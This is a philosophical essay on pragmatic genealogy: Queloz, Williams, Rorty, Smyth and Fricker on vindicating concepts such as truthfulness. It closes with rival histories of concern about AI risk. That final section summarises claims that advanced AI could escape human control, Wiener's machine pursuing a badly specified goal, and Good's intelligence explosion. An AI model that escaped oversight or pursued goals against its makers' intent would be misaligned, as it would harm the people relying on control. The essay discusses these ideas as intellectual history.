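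The test would be useless if it ruled out every belief that power had helped to produce. Teachers have power over the pupils who learn chemistry from them, and Queloz warns that rejecting all such beliefs "would invalidate far too much". A pupil can learn how her school taught her chemistry and still believe it, because people with no connection to the school can repeat the experiments. Queloz adds that the difference between education and brainwashing is partly ethical, and that people have to keep working it out in light of their other values. This is sensible, but it means a landowner and a tenant may disagree about whether the school in the valley fails the test.

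The test also requires some distinction between reason and power, which the more extreme deniers reject. Williams thinks a minority makes a tactical mistake when it says that everything is power, because it lacks power. He recalls the head of an English department who, when colleagues accused him of being an agent of the power structure, wished he could have told them they were right and fired them.

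Truthfulness does well on the test. Parents have power over the children they teach not to lie, and the parents benefit from the lesson. But children who realise this can still value honesty, because they too need to rely on what people tell them. The tenants' deference, by contrast, lasts only as long as they misunderstand it. Queloz similarly says that people need not become less truthful when they learn what truthfulness does for them, even though its usefulness cannot be their only motive.

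### Rorty on truth and justification

Rorty, whom Williams counted among the moderate deniers, thought that the idea of truth adds nothing to the idea of justification. A person who wants true beliefs checks the evidence, consults other people and answers their objections, and so does a person who wants beliefs she can justify to well-informed people. In his review for the London Review of Books, Rorty saw no point in saying that this one activity has two aims.

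Williams replies that justifying a belief means giving a reason to think it true, not just making it attractive. Brainwashing can also produce agreement, so Rorty has to explain how it differs from a discussion among scientists. Rorty answers that people justify their methods to one another just as they justify their beliefs. Europeans, for example, used to settle questions about astronomy by consulting Scripture, and argued themselves out of the practice. Rorty thinks there is nothing more to say about whether those arguments were really good or only effective. He holds that nobody can step outside all human methods and compare them with the world, and he suspects Williams of believing that philosophers can.

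Williams agrees that nobody can compare our representations as a whole with the world as it is in itself. But people can distinguish truth from justification without doing that. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a villager who shouts that a bear is coming when the "bear" is always an enemy in a bear suit, to show that a false belief can be sincere, reasonable and useful. The case also shows why the villagers need both "true" and "justified". When the costume slips, they will say that the warning was justified but false all along, and they don't need to compare all their representations with the world to see this. Rorty could say that by "false" they mean only that a better-informed audience would now reject the warning. But he would then have to explain what makes this audience better informed, and the obvious explanation is that it has seen the man inside the suit.

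Rorty also asked what behaviour would show that people value honesty for its own sake. If you ask them why it is good, they tend to appeal to other goods, saying for example that society would break down if everybody lied. Queloz answers that someone who values truth intrinsically will be readier to look for it when it is of no other use to her, and to tell it when she would do better to keep quiet. She may also know that honesty has benefits, just as someone who loves music for its own sake may know that it helps him to sleep.

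Williams also argues from Rorty's own aims. Rorty wanted people to stop worrying about truth and to care about solidarity, democracy and the prevention of cruelty. Williams thinks that inquiry has had useful results largely because inquirers insisted on the truth whether or not they expected it to be useful. He calls them "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded", and complains that pragmatists like Rorty rarely ask whether the benefits would survive if everyone came to see truth as only a means to them. Queloz thinks this defeats Rorty on his own terms, because it gives a practical reason for valuing truth as more than a practical tool.

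Rorty wants people to remain careful about evidence. He says in his review that much of what is best about the modern West depends on separating truth-seeking from wish-fulfilment, and he thinks people can keep doing this without believing that they answer to anything beyond one another. A scientist whose colleagues have all accepted her flattering result is a difficult case for him. If she wants only their agreement, she already has it and has no reason to run the experiment again. If she does run it again, Rorty can say that she is seeking the agreement of later scientists who will know more than her colleagues do. But then she cares about satisfying people she will never meet, on the strength of evidence that nobody has yet seen, which is hard to distinguish from caring about the truth.

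## What a practical vindication justifies, and for whom

Hume, Craig and Williams each defend an idea by arguing that people need it. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), Queloz argues that they share the method of pragmatic genealogy, which Nietzsche and Miranda Fricker have also used. In *Précis* (2024), a summary of the book, he adds that such a genealogy may include needs that only some societies have had.

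Suppose a genealogist wanted to defend the practice of apologising. Her argument, in the form that Queloz gives such arguments, would run roughly like this:

1. People in a small community need to live at peace, but they sometimes hurt one another by accident, and a victim cannot easily tell an accident from an attack.
2. They therefore need a way to stop accidents from starting feuds.
3. Apologies would meet this need.
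4. People could come to apologise by small steps, since they already look distressed when they hurt someone by mistake, and often try to help.
5. We have much the same needs, in much the same circumstances.

Queloz would infer from the first four premises that a community like this would be bound to start apologising if it lasted, and that doing so would be rational. The fifth premise extends the argument to us. The best explanation of why we apologise is that apologising prevents feuds, so we have some reason to continue, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. He calls the fifth premise the argument's "soft underbelly".

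### Whether the need persists

The fifth premise is weak because people's circumstances change. Smyth pressed this point in 2017 against several accounts of the origins of morality, including Philip Kitcher's, and Queloz discusses his objection at length. Kitcher's explanation works for groups of 50 to 150 people, where someone who cheats a neighbour will soon have to deal with him again. Game theorists call the effect of such expected meetings the shadow of the future. The effect is much weaker in a city, where a driver who cuts in front of you will probably never see you again. Smyth concludes that Kitcher cannot infer what morality does for us from what it did for those small groups. He uses the term "continuity failure" for the error of inferring an idea's present function from its original one when the original conditions have gone.

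A genealogist could describe the original conditions more generally so that they also fit modern society, since our ancestors lived in groups and had to get along, as we do. Smyth thinks a description that broad could not explain why morality arose, because he doubts that morality would have evolved among people as numerous, safe and well supplied as we are. If he is right, the genealogist has to choose between explaining morality's origin and explaining its present use.

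Queloz accepts that the conditions must persist, though he notes that they may do so in only part of a society, such as a family or a football club. He thinks Craig, Williams and Fricker can meet this requirement in two ways. They describe their imagined communities so generally that the description fits almost any society. They also derive the need for an idea from needs that people have anyway. Whether people want water, medicine or revenge, they will do better if they can find out about their surroundings and avoid needless conflict. Queloz calls such needs structural because they hardly depend on what else people want. From there the genealogist argues step by step to a less obvious need, such as the need for a concept of knowledge. She therefore gives reasons to think that this need persists, rather than just assuming it.

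Smyth replies that any two situations look alike if one describes them vaguely enough. People in a state of nature would hunt because they need food and there are animals nearby. People in modern Western countries also need food, and most live within half a day's walk of some animals, yet hardly any would go hungry if they gave up hunting. Hunting was necessary in the state of nature because food was scarce and nobody else would supply it, and the general description leaves this out. Under the stricter test Smyth proposes, the genealogist has to describe the model in enough detail to explain why its members would develop the practice, and those details also have to be true of us.

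Craig's account seems to pass this test. His villagers need good informants because nobody can find out everything alone, or check an answer before getting it. Both conditions also hold for a patient choosing a surgeon. They are more pressing in a large society, where there is more that any one person does not know.

Apologies do less well. In a village, an apology is believable partly because everyone can soon see whether the speaker has become more careful. A bank that apologises to a million customers for an error cannot offer them that assurance, and may be apologising only because its lawyers advised it to. The genealogy supports apologies between neighbours, but someone who thinks banks should apologise needs another argument. Such mixed results are a good reason to follow Queloz's advice to examine one idea at a time. He thinks any function that morality as a whole might have is likely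 to be too vague to be informative.

Smyth also doubts that a useful practice is bound to develop. Equality between men and women is almost certainly a great benefit to a society, he says, but for thousands of years other practices kept people from considering it. This objection weakens the explanation of why a practice arose more than it weakens the case for keeping it. If we can see that an idea meets a need of ours, we have a reason to keep it, even if our ancestors were lucky to think of it.

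### Who has the reason

A need gives a reason only to people who want it met. Queloz therefore describes a genealogy as connecting an idea, the need it serves, and the addressee (the person being told the genealogy). If the addressee cares about the need, they have reason to care about the idea.

The same history can therefore vindicate an idea for one person and subvert it for another. Testini's *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) quotes an example from Queloz and Cueni, who suggest that the concept of chastity may serve people who feel a need to restrain women's sexual behaviour. A father who wants to control his daughters learns from this that the concept is useful to him, while his daughters learn that they have good reason to stop thinking in terms of chastity.

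Addressees also have expectations about where a worthwhile idea must come from. Someone who thinks that the value of truth must come from a Platonic realm will find Williams's story about pooling information deflating. Testini points out that her expectation affects whether she recognises the reason to value truth, not whether she has it. A camper who believes that the gods control the weather still has a reason to check the forecast. This seems right about expectations, but it does not apply to needs. The daughters don't want what chastity is for, so they have not overlooked a reason to value it.

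A genealogist can persuade only people who already care about something relevant to her argument. Queloz (2024) says in *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering* that Hume and Williams were not addressing anyone like Callicles, the character in Plato's *Gorgias* who rejects the authority of morality. Williams was addressing people who already value truth but have begun to suspect that this value makes no sense in a natural world, or that everything comes down to power. When a genealogist tells them that "we" value something, she invites them to consider whether they do.

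Even when a group has a reason to keep a practice, some of its members may not. Queloz concedes that much of the value of my honesty is its value to other people, so the reason belongs primarily to the group. He thinks most individuals will still be moved by the thought that the practice would break down if everyone cheated. Smyth raises the harder case of slavery. He notes that Hume had to bring in politicians who teach people to esteem property to explain why people respect it in a large society. But governments have also protected property in human beings. An enslaved person would have more of her basic needs met if there were no property rules, so Hume's genealogy seems to give her no reason to support them, or at most one so weak that she could reasonably ignore it.

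Smyth is right about the institution she lives under, but she may still have a use for the idea of property. Frederick Douglass, while enslaved in Baltimore, earned wages in the shipyards and had to hand them over to his master. He later wrote that his master had the same right to the money as a pirate, which implies that the wages belonged to Douglass. Hume's account helps explain why Douglass would want a rule protecting his earnings, but it gave him no reason to respect Maryland's actual rules.

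### Usefulness and truth

A practical vindication can give people a reason to use a concept or continue a practice, but it is not evidence that a belief is true. The difference is easy to miss when the belief accompanies the practice.

People in a fishing village might believe that the drowned live on in comfort on an island beyond the horizon. The belief consoles widows and makes parents willing to let their sons go to sea to catch the fish the village depends on for food. A genealogist who traces the belief to these needs may be right about why it has lasted. But the villagers would need consolation just as much if there were no island, so if that need fully explains their belief, the belief is no evidence that the island exists. And if ships have crossed that water for years without finding land, the island is very unlikely to exist.

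The usefulness of believing that the drowned live happily on an island can still give someone a reason to act. A priest, for example, might decide not to argue with a dying fisherman who believes it. But the fisherman cannot comfort himself by reflecting that the belief is comforting, because his comfort comes from thinking that the island exists. People can, by contrast, go on valuing honesty after they learn what it does for them. The belief in the island may also be less useful than it looks, since a captain who is sure that the drowned are happy may take his crew out in a storm.

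The villagers also put lamps in their windows on the anniversary of a drowning. They began this custom to signal to the island, but the lamps also bring neighbours to sit with the widow. A woman who has stopped believing in the island can keep the custom for the company it brings, and a genealogy that included this effect would vindicate the custom to her without vindicating the belief.

In *The Philosopher as Reverse-Engineer*, Prescott-Couch (2024) uses a religious example to argue against Williams's account of intrinsic value. He imagines a community whose members coherently value praying to Jesus Christ for its own sake, and who would fall into selfishness and despair if they stopped. The community seems to meet both of Williams's conditions. But Prescott-Couch says that whether its prayers have intrinsic value surely depends on whether there is a Jesus Christ.

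Queloz answers that we have to ask who is judging. An ethnographer can record that people value something for its own sake and still judge, by her own values, that it has no such value. If people examine one of their own values and the explanation they find doesn't weaken their confidence in it, he thinks they will judge that what they value is valuable. This explains how an outsider can disagree with the community, but it doesn't help a member who wonders whether she is mistaken. Williams would do better to require that people could go on valuing the thing if they knew the relevant facts. Prayer, as this community understands it, would fail that requirement if nobody hears it, whereas honesty doesn't depend on any such fact.

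Prescott-Couch also suspects that the method relies on a "stingy axiology", a theory of value on which most things matter only as means to a few basic ends. Queloz replies that the value of a concept is distinct from the value of what it refers to. Even if we could explain why the concept of happiness is useful, nobody would conclude that happiness matters only because it is useful. He also distinguishes the reasons a concept leads us to notice, such as a friend's trust, from our reasons for having the concept, such as the need to pool information.

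Prescott-Couch objects that if learning that a practice is useful should raise our confidence in it, then learning that part of it is useless should presumably lower our confidence in that part, and we would feel pressure to redesign everything for efficiency. But this follows only if people had been relying on the practice's usefulness. Someone who loves opera may never have supposed that it benefits society, so discovering that it doesn't would give her no reason to stop going.

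A more serious limit is that a need may support something much less specific than what people want to defend. On Hume's account, rules of justice prevent quarrels over possessions. Prescott-Couch objects that this describes the job of justice but not how to do it. A rule that the eldest child inherits everything may prevent quarrels, and so may a rule that all the children share equally. The need for peace is a reason to have some settled rule, but it will not help a family decide which rule is just. Queloz replies that his primary aim is to explain why we have anything like the concepts we do. That is a legitimate aim, but a genealogist who adopts it cannot claim to have vindicated the details of those concepts.

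### Justifying a practice and excusing people

A practice can meet a need that nobody would object to and still be wrong. Testini discusses cultures of honour, in which a man must answer insults with violence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen proposed in 1996 that such cultures arise where property is easy to steal and no reliable authority protects it, as in many traditional herding societies. A man known to fight over small insults is dangerous to rob, so his reputation protects his animals and family.

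Nisbett and Cohen studied honour in the American South, where people can now call the police. Anyone who defended the practice there by appealing to its original function would therefore commit a continuity failure. But that function may have persisted for the Moraca tribe in nineteenth-century Montenegro, and it may persist in city neighbourhoods where people cannot rely on the police.

It would be strange to conclude that violence over insults is therefore fine in those places. Testini argues that a vindication can either justify a practice or merely excuse the people who follow it. A justification shows that an act was permissible, or at least less wrong than it seemed. An excuse shows that the person deserves less blame, even though the act was wrong. He compares two men who each beat up someone who mocked them in public. Tony lives in a poor and violent area and needs his reputation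 to stay safe, while Jason is middle-class and lives somewhere less hostile. Even if both acted wrongly, walking away would have been much worse for Tony, so we should blame him less.

Testini extends this to people who sincerely believe that honour permits violence. He contrasts them with Germans who supported genocide because, on the historian Daniel Goldhagen's account, they already regarded Jews as wicked. Their moral error came from contempt for other people, which hardly excuses it, whereas the belief in honour arose from dangerous circumstances and so is weaker evidence of bad character.

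What bystanders should do depends on whether the genealogy justifies or merely excuses. If Tony was justified, they should at least not have interfered. If he only has an excuse, they should not have helped him, and they may condemn the beating while treating Tony leniently.

Testini considers this ambiguity a virtue, since a genealogy may still excuse people when its addressees refuse to accept it as a justification. He concedes, though, that the pressure people are under excuses them, not the usefulness of the practice. Southerners who inherited a code of honour that no longer protects them also have some excuse, but a weaker one, because they have had more opportunity to notice that the code does harm. A genealogy that only excuses gives Tony's neighbours a reason to be lenient with him but gives nobody a reason to keep the code, and everyone in the area would be better off with police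 they could trust.

### Whether the method can vindicate anything

Smyth argues that the method could make even racial hierarchy look good. He imagines some two hundred elves whose skins come in five colours. They take turns at every job, so nobody becomes good at anything, and they often go hungry. One elf suggests that they specialise, and another suggests assigning the jobs by colour, so that the green elves fish and hunt, the brown elves heal the sick, and so on. The elves prosper. We also need to divide our labour, we also differ in skin colour, and in many Western countries people of different races tend to do different jobs. Queloz's argument therefore seems to imply that the point of racial concepts is to divide labour, and that we should be thankful for them.

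Smyth finds this conclusion offensive and means his readers to as well. He thinks it would be obtuse to look for a difference between the elves and us, because the problem is that we already know where racial concepts came from. He cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who drew on historical sources to argue that Europeans came to believe in inferior races because the belief rationalised the conquest and slavery from which they profited.

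Queloz could reply that his argument requires the need to be the best explanation of why we have the practice, and that Mills's explanation of race is far better. He also holds that a vindicatory history must give people a reason to prefer the practice to its rivals. The elves have excellent reason to specialise, but they could assign the jobs by talent or by drawing lots. Queloz says in his summary of the book that one advantage of a model is that we can change its conditions to find out what the need depends on. If all the elves were green, they would still need to divide the work, so they never needed racial concepts in particular. Anyone who experiments with the story in this way will find the mistake, but no experiment with elves would show them who profited, as Mills's work does.

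Smyth would say that the first of these defences concedes his point. If a documented history is better than an imaginary one, we might as well begin with the documents. He calls this the collapse objection, because a genealogist who makes her model realistic enough to trust ends up doing ordinary historical and social research. We have detailed histories of property, gender, class and government, and he wonders what is left for imaginary ones to explain.

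### Models and histories

Other critics have asked what the imaginary part of the method contributes, including Roth (2024) in *Made or Found?*, part of an *Analysis* symposium on Queloz's book. As Queloz reports the objection, the book's title leads readers to expect origins, but "reverse-engineering" in the subtitle suggests an interest only in what our concepts do for us now and how to improve them. Prescott-Couch says that these models often contain no information about origins, so people who use them aren't inferring anything from an origin. He adds that philosophers can usually describe what a concept does without a story. The political theorist Charles Beitz, for instance, uses no state of nature when he explains human rights as a concept that marks out matters serious enough to justify action by other countries.

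Queloz answers that his critics are wrong to treat models and history as opposites. A genealogist who offers only a model makes no claim about the past. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that one might gradually turn an ellipse into a circle to show how the shapes are related, without suggesting that either had developed from the other. But a genealogist can then add real events, as Williams did with ancient Greece and eighteenth-century France. The result is an outline of a history, which may be wrong about the past. Queloz admits that parts of his book encourage Roth's reading. He was writing against a common view that genealogy is simply history, and was perhaps too eager to distance himself from it.

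Prescott-Couch agrees that a model can help explain the past if a practice arose partly because it served the need. He adds that a good reason for a practice causes people to adopt it only if someone is responding to that reason.

The evidence a genealogist needs therefore depends on the conclusion she wants to draw. If she says that people came to apologise because apologies prevented feuds, evidence that apologies began as a way for servants to show submission would count against her. If she only recommends apologising, she needs evidence about what apologies do now.

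Smyth suspects that philosophers like models partly because of a taste for purity, by which he means a preference for clean theories that they can assess from an armchair, without drawing on other disciplines. This is different from the demand for pure origins that Queloz and Cueni attack. He objects to passages in which Queloz praises idealisation for cutting out "noise". An enslaved person's misery, he says, is powerful evidence that Hume's account of property is too optimistic, and should not be dismissed as noise. He also thinks the comparison with scientific models gives philosophers too much credit. Astronomers can treat planets as perfect spheres because the laws of physics entail that the difference will not matter, but nobody has laws of society from which a philosopher could work out what she can safely leave out.

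This is a fair warning, and it counts most heavily against Hume, because property has a long documented history full of conquest and slavery. It is less damaging to Craig and Williams. Smyth allows that the method might help with practices whose histories we know little about, though he doubts there are many. Telling others what we know is probably such a practice, because people were doing it long before anyone could write.

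Also in the symposium, Misak (2024), in *The Standards Problem in Conceptual Engineering*, pressed Queloz on how to decide which concepts are worth having, since philosophers who agree to judge concepts by their effects still disagree about how to judge the effects. Queloz answers that the addressee supplies the standard. She can appeal to anything she cares about, as long as it is not too closely tied to the concept under examination. A duellist, for example, cannot defend honour by pointing out that it helps him avoid dishonour.

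This answer makes the method more flexible but also easier to abuse. A plantation owner who wanted cheap labour could have found racial concepts very useful. If Mills is right about their origin, an accurate genealogy of race would have vindicated those concepts to him. A critic would then have to argue against the owner's aims, and the genealogy could not provide that argument.

### A vindication that asks for reform

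Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) defends testimonial justice, a virtue that people mostly lack. It is the virtue of correcting for prejudice when judging what other people say. Suppose a factory cleaner reports a smell of gas, and the manager ignores her because of her accent. He and everyone else in the building lose information they need.

Fricker starts from the same need for shared information as Craig and Williams, but she also builds differences of power into her state of nature, which Smyth takes to be a way of matching it to real societies. As Queloz explains, Fricker then argues in the opposite direction from Craig, who began with a concept that people use everywhere and looked for a need that would explain why. She argues that because everyone has the need, testimonial justice ought to be everywhere too, although people have achieved it only in some places. Her genealogy gives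 them a reason to practise it more widely and a way to measure progress, by checking whether good information is still going to waste.

Williams was wary of using genealogies to design new concepts. As Queloz reports, he thought people had to live with a concept before they could recognise that it had helped them to live. This worry mostly doesn't apply to Fricker's proposal, because people already know what it is to give a speaker a fair hearing and sometimes manage it.

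Williams's worry applies more strongly to Damian Cueni's proposal about international bodies, which Queloz also describes. Within a state, citizens use ideas such as democracy and the separation of powers to tell legitimate authority from mere coercion. The World Trade Organization is unlikely to meet standards designed for states. Cueni suggests working out what those ideas achieve for citizens within a state, then looking for another way to achieve it internationally. A genealogist can say what the replacement should do, but can't say whether it will succeed, because nobody has lived with it yet.

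The need for information does not explain everything that is wrong with the manager's behaviour. If somebody else had already reported the gas, ignoring the cleaner would have deprived nobody of information, but she would still have a complaint against him. And not everyone wants the information. A mine owner may prefer not to believe his miners about the dust, because he would have to pay for ventilation. Fricker's genealogy gives the miners a reason to demand a fair hearing, but to get one from the owner, they will have to appeal to something else he cares about or take him to court.

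## Rival histories of concern about AI risk

Concern about AI risk consists of the belief that advanced AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, and the practice of studying and guarding against this danger. It is recent enough to have left written records from the start, whereas Hume had to imagine how property arose, and Craig how people came to have a word for "know", because both are older than writing. Critics trace the concern to eugenics, to religious prophecy or to the business interests of AI companies. More sympathetic writers trace it to a line of mathematicians and scientists, or to the discovery that species can die out. None of these writers calls a history "subversive" or "vindicatory", and nobody else seems to have applied those terms to AI risk.

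### Eugenics and the TESCREAL bundle

The best-known hostile history is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they trace the values behind much of this effort to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

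Gebru and Torres place seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL, between eugenics and today's AI companies. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings. Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses us, and cosmists hope our descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle in *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a 2023 public conversation with Gebru.

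The link to eugenics runs through transhumanism. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton and tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to promise the same improvement within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connects the later movements, since he took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and went on to help found longtermism. Torres says that Bostrom first defined "existential risk" in transhumanist terms.

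Gebru and Torres include fear of AI in this history because they regard the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Many of the same people and funders believe in both, expecting AGI to bring paradise if it goes well and extinction if it goes badly. According to Gebru, alarm about Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, and people who thought OpenAI was not committed enough to effective altruism left to found Anthropic. Torres's 2023 series of articles in Truthdig, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, likewise traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins.

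The paper concludes that the worry does harm. In Jaiswal's summary, talk of existential risk lets companies describe themselves as protectors of humanity while they release unsafe products and avoid answering for them. Gebru and Torres also think AGI would be unsafe, but their reason is that nobody can design proper tests for a system with no defined purpose.

Torres considers separately whether the worry is true. In a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres points out that "existential risk" has two meanings. Bostrom uses it for anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential, which Torres takes to mean a future of space colonies and enormous numbers of digital people. Torres sees no reason to mourn the loss of that future. Everyone should care about extinction in the ordinary sense, but Torres thinks nobody has plausibly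 explained how an AGI could kill every human being. This last objection does not rely on eugenics, and it would be just as strong or weak if transhumanism had never existed.

Other critics infer more from the history. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) surveys the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and those in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It reports that some ethicists think these ideologies undermine the alignment researchers' moral and intellectual legitimacy. Some also attribute the focus on extinction to class, arguing that AI is unlikely to hurt members of an elite unless it hurts everyone else first.

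Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, use the TESCREAL history to explain what safety researchers leave out. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro attribute this neglect to the field's intellectual roots. But the numbers are low partly because they gave each paper one main subject and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination could not count as a safety paper. The remaining neglect may be real, but a count of papers can't show that it comes from eugenics.

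### Replies to the TESCREAL history

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Yet they agree that human minds are not unique and that AI is among the most important technologies for the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

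Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman or settling other galaxies. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who believe AI might drive us extinct within thirty years will give it priority, and those who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever either group thinks of transhumanism.

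Gebru and Torres had already answered part of this. Jaiswal quotes their statement that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to AGI "even though not everyone associated with the goal" accepts them. In the 2023 conversation, Gebru defends using a single acronym because the movements share members and conferences. She also says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who now warn about it, came from outside these movements. She connects Hinton's warnings with his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's with a conversation he had with Max Tegmark, who runs an organisation concerned with existential risk. She explains their warnings by whom they knew and says little about the reasons they give.

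A transhumanist might object that enhancement would be voluntary, unlike the forced sterilisations of the past. Torres replies that even a "liberal" eugenics would restrict people's freedom in practice. Gebru and Torres also doubt that the movement has abandoned the old prejudices, and cite its members' support for the work of Charles Murray, notorious for his claims about race and intelligence.

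### Prophecies of the end

Gebru calls the TESCREAL outlook a secular religion. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot develops a similar comparison in much more detail, finding six stages in Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world. The world is corrupt, a prophet warns of disaster, and a time of suffering follows. Humanity then comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and the survivors enter paradise. In the AI version, the suffering is mass unemployment and social upheaval, and a misaligned superintelligence resembles the Antichrist, who deceives people by seeming kind. The few engineers able to align it take the place of the divine rescuer.

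Thelot concludes that these similarities make the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot does not claim to have shown that AI is safe, but does treat the warnings as unsupported by concluding that policymakers can largely set them aside.

The last stage fits AI's enthusiasts better than its pessimists. Thelot writes that in both stories the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive, but Yudkowsky expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Thelot also doesn't document how one story gave rise to the other. The comparison would be a stronger genealogy if Thelot identified people who had taken the pattern from religion and applied it to machines.

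Scholars have argued about this kind of claim before. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was Christian hope in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that modern thinkers had inherited questions from Christianity, such as where history is going, but had answered them in their own way. In Blumenberg's view, an old religious question about the end of the world may still get a new answer.

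### A strategy for AI companies

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins its history in December 1953, when tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives have done something new by directing attention to the harm future products might do, rather than casting doubt on the harm their products do now.

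Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives joined a call for a moratorium on new language models, which Kayser-Bril says none of them observed. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules American companies had written. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He doubts the executives planned this in a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

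Kayser-Bril concludes that extinction talk is harmful because it protects companies from regulation. He also considers it poorly supported and says it owes more to *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than to facts. His history bears mainly on the charge of harm. It explains why politicians began talking about extinction in 2023, but the idea is much older than the companies.

Some of Kayser-Bril's details need correcting. He says that earlier government documents, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. But a White House report from that year, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct. It also advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, so he is right that officials' priorities changed. He attributes the extinction warning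 that von der Leyen repeated to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but so did Hinton and Bengio, and a nonprofit organisation published it.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) contains a more academic version of the argument. It uses the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that distract people from urgent problems. On this account, promises of salvation and threats of extinction both make AGI look unavoidable, which helps justify leaving a few people in control of it. That would be harmful whether or not anyone could build AGI.

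### From Butler to Good

People who take the danger seriously usually trace the concern to other thinkers. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to society, begins with the writers Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek and continues with the scientists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Their arguments were less alike than they appear in such a list, which gives the impression that one clear-sighted person after another noticed the same danger.

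Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand in 1863 when he published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines evolve much as animals do, but faster, with people choosing which ones survive. He predicted that machines would come to treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs, keeping them well fed but no longer in charge. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how serious he was. Two years later he published a piece that described machines as extra limbs that make people more powerful. He returned to the first idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of being ruled by them.

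In a 1951 lecture, Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in the novel *Erewhon*. He thought a machine that could learn from experience would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since it would not die and could improve its thinking by talking to other machines. In a radio talk the same year, he said that even if people kept machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, the human species would feel greatly humbled. He made his prediction with some dry humour and did not propose a plan for preventing machines from taking control.

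Wiener, a mathematician who studied control systems, made a different argument in *Science* in 1960. He thought a machine could be dangerous if it pursued a goal that its makers had described badly and acted too fast for anyone to stop it, even if it didn't want power and wasn't more intelligent than people in general. He gave the example of a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules leave out something that matters to the country, the machine may get a winning score while destroying the country. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, a problem that alignment researchers still work on.

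I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1965 as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

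*TASRA* credits Good with pointing out that rapid self-improvement threatens human control, but he mentioned that threat only in a proviso. His 1965 article recommends building the machine, and opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". But James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good later suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

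### How extinction became thinkable

In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan traces the broader idea that humanity could disappear for good. He argues that nobody could really think this before modern times. Ancient and medieval thinkers imagined terrible disasters, but they assumed that whatever was valuable would survive or return. Many believed that nature could not permanently lose anything it could produce.

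In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, people accepted that planets could be destroyed but remained calm, because they believed other worlds were full of people. Moynihan describes how this confidence faded. Philosophers realised that an empty universe seems wasteful only by human standards, which are no guide to what is out there. Geologists found remains of species that no longer existed anywhere. By the 1770s, mathematicians were calculating the odds that a comet would hit the Earth. The danger still seemed remote until the twentieth century, when nuclear weapons gave people a plausible way to destroy themselves.

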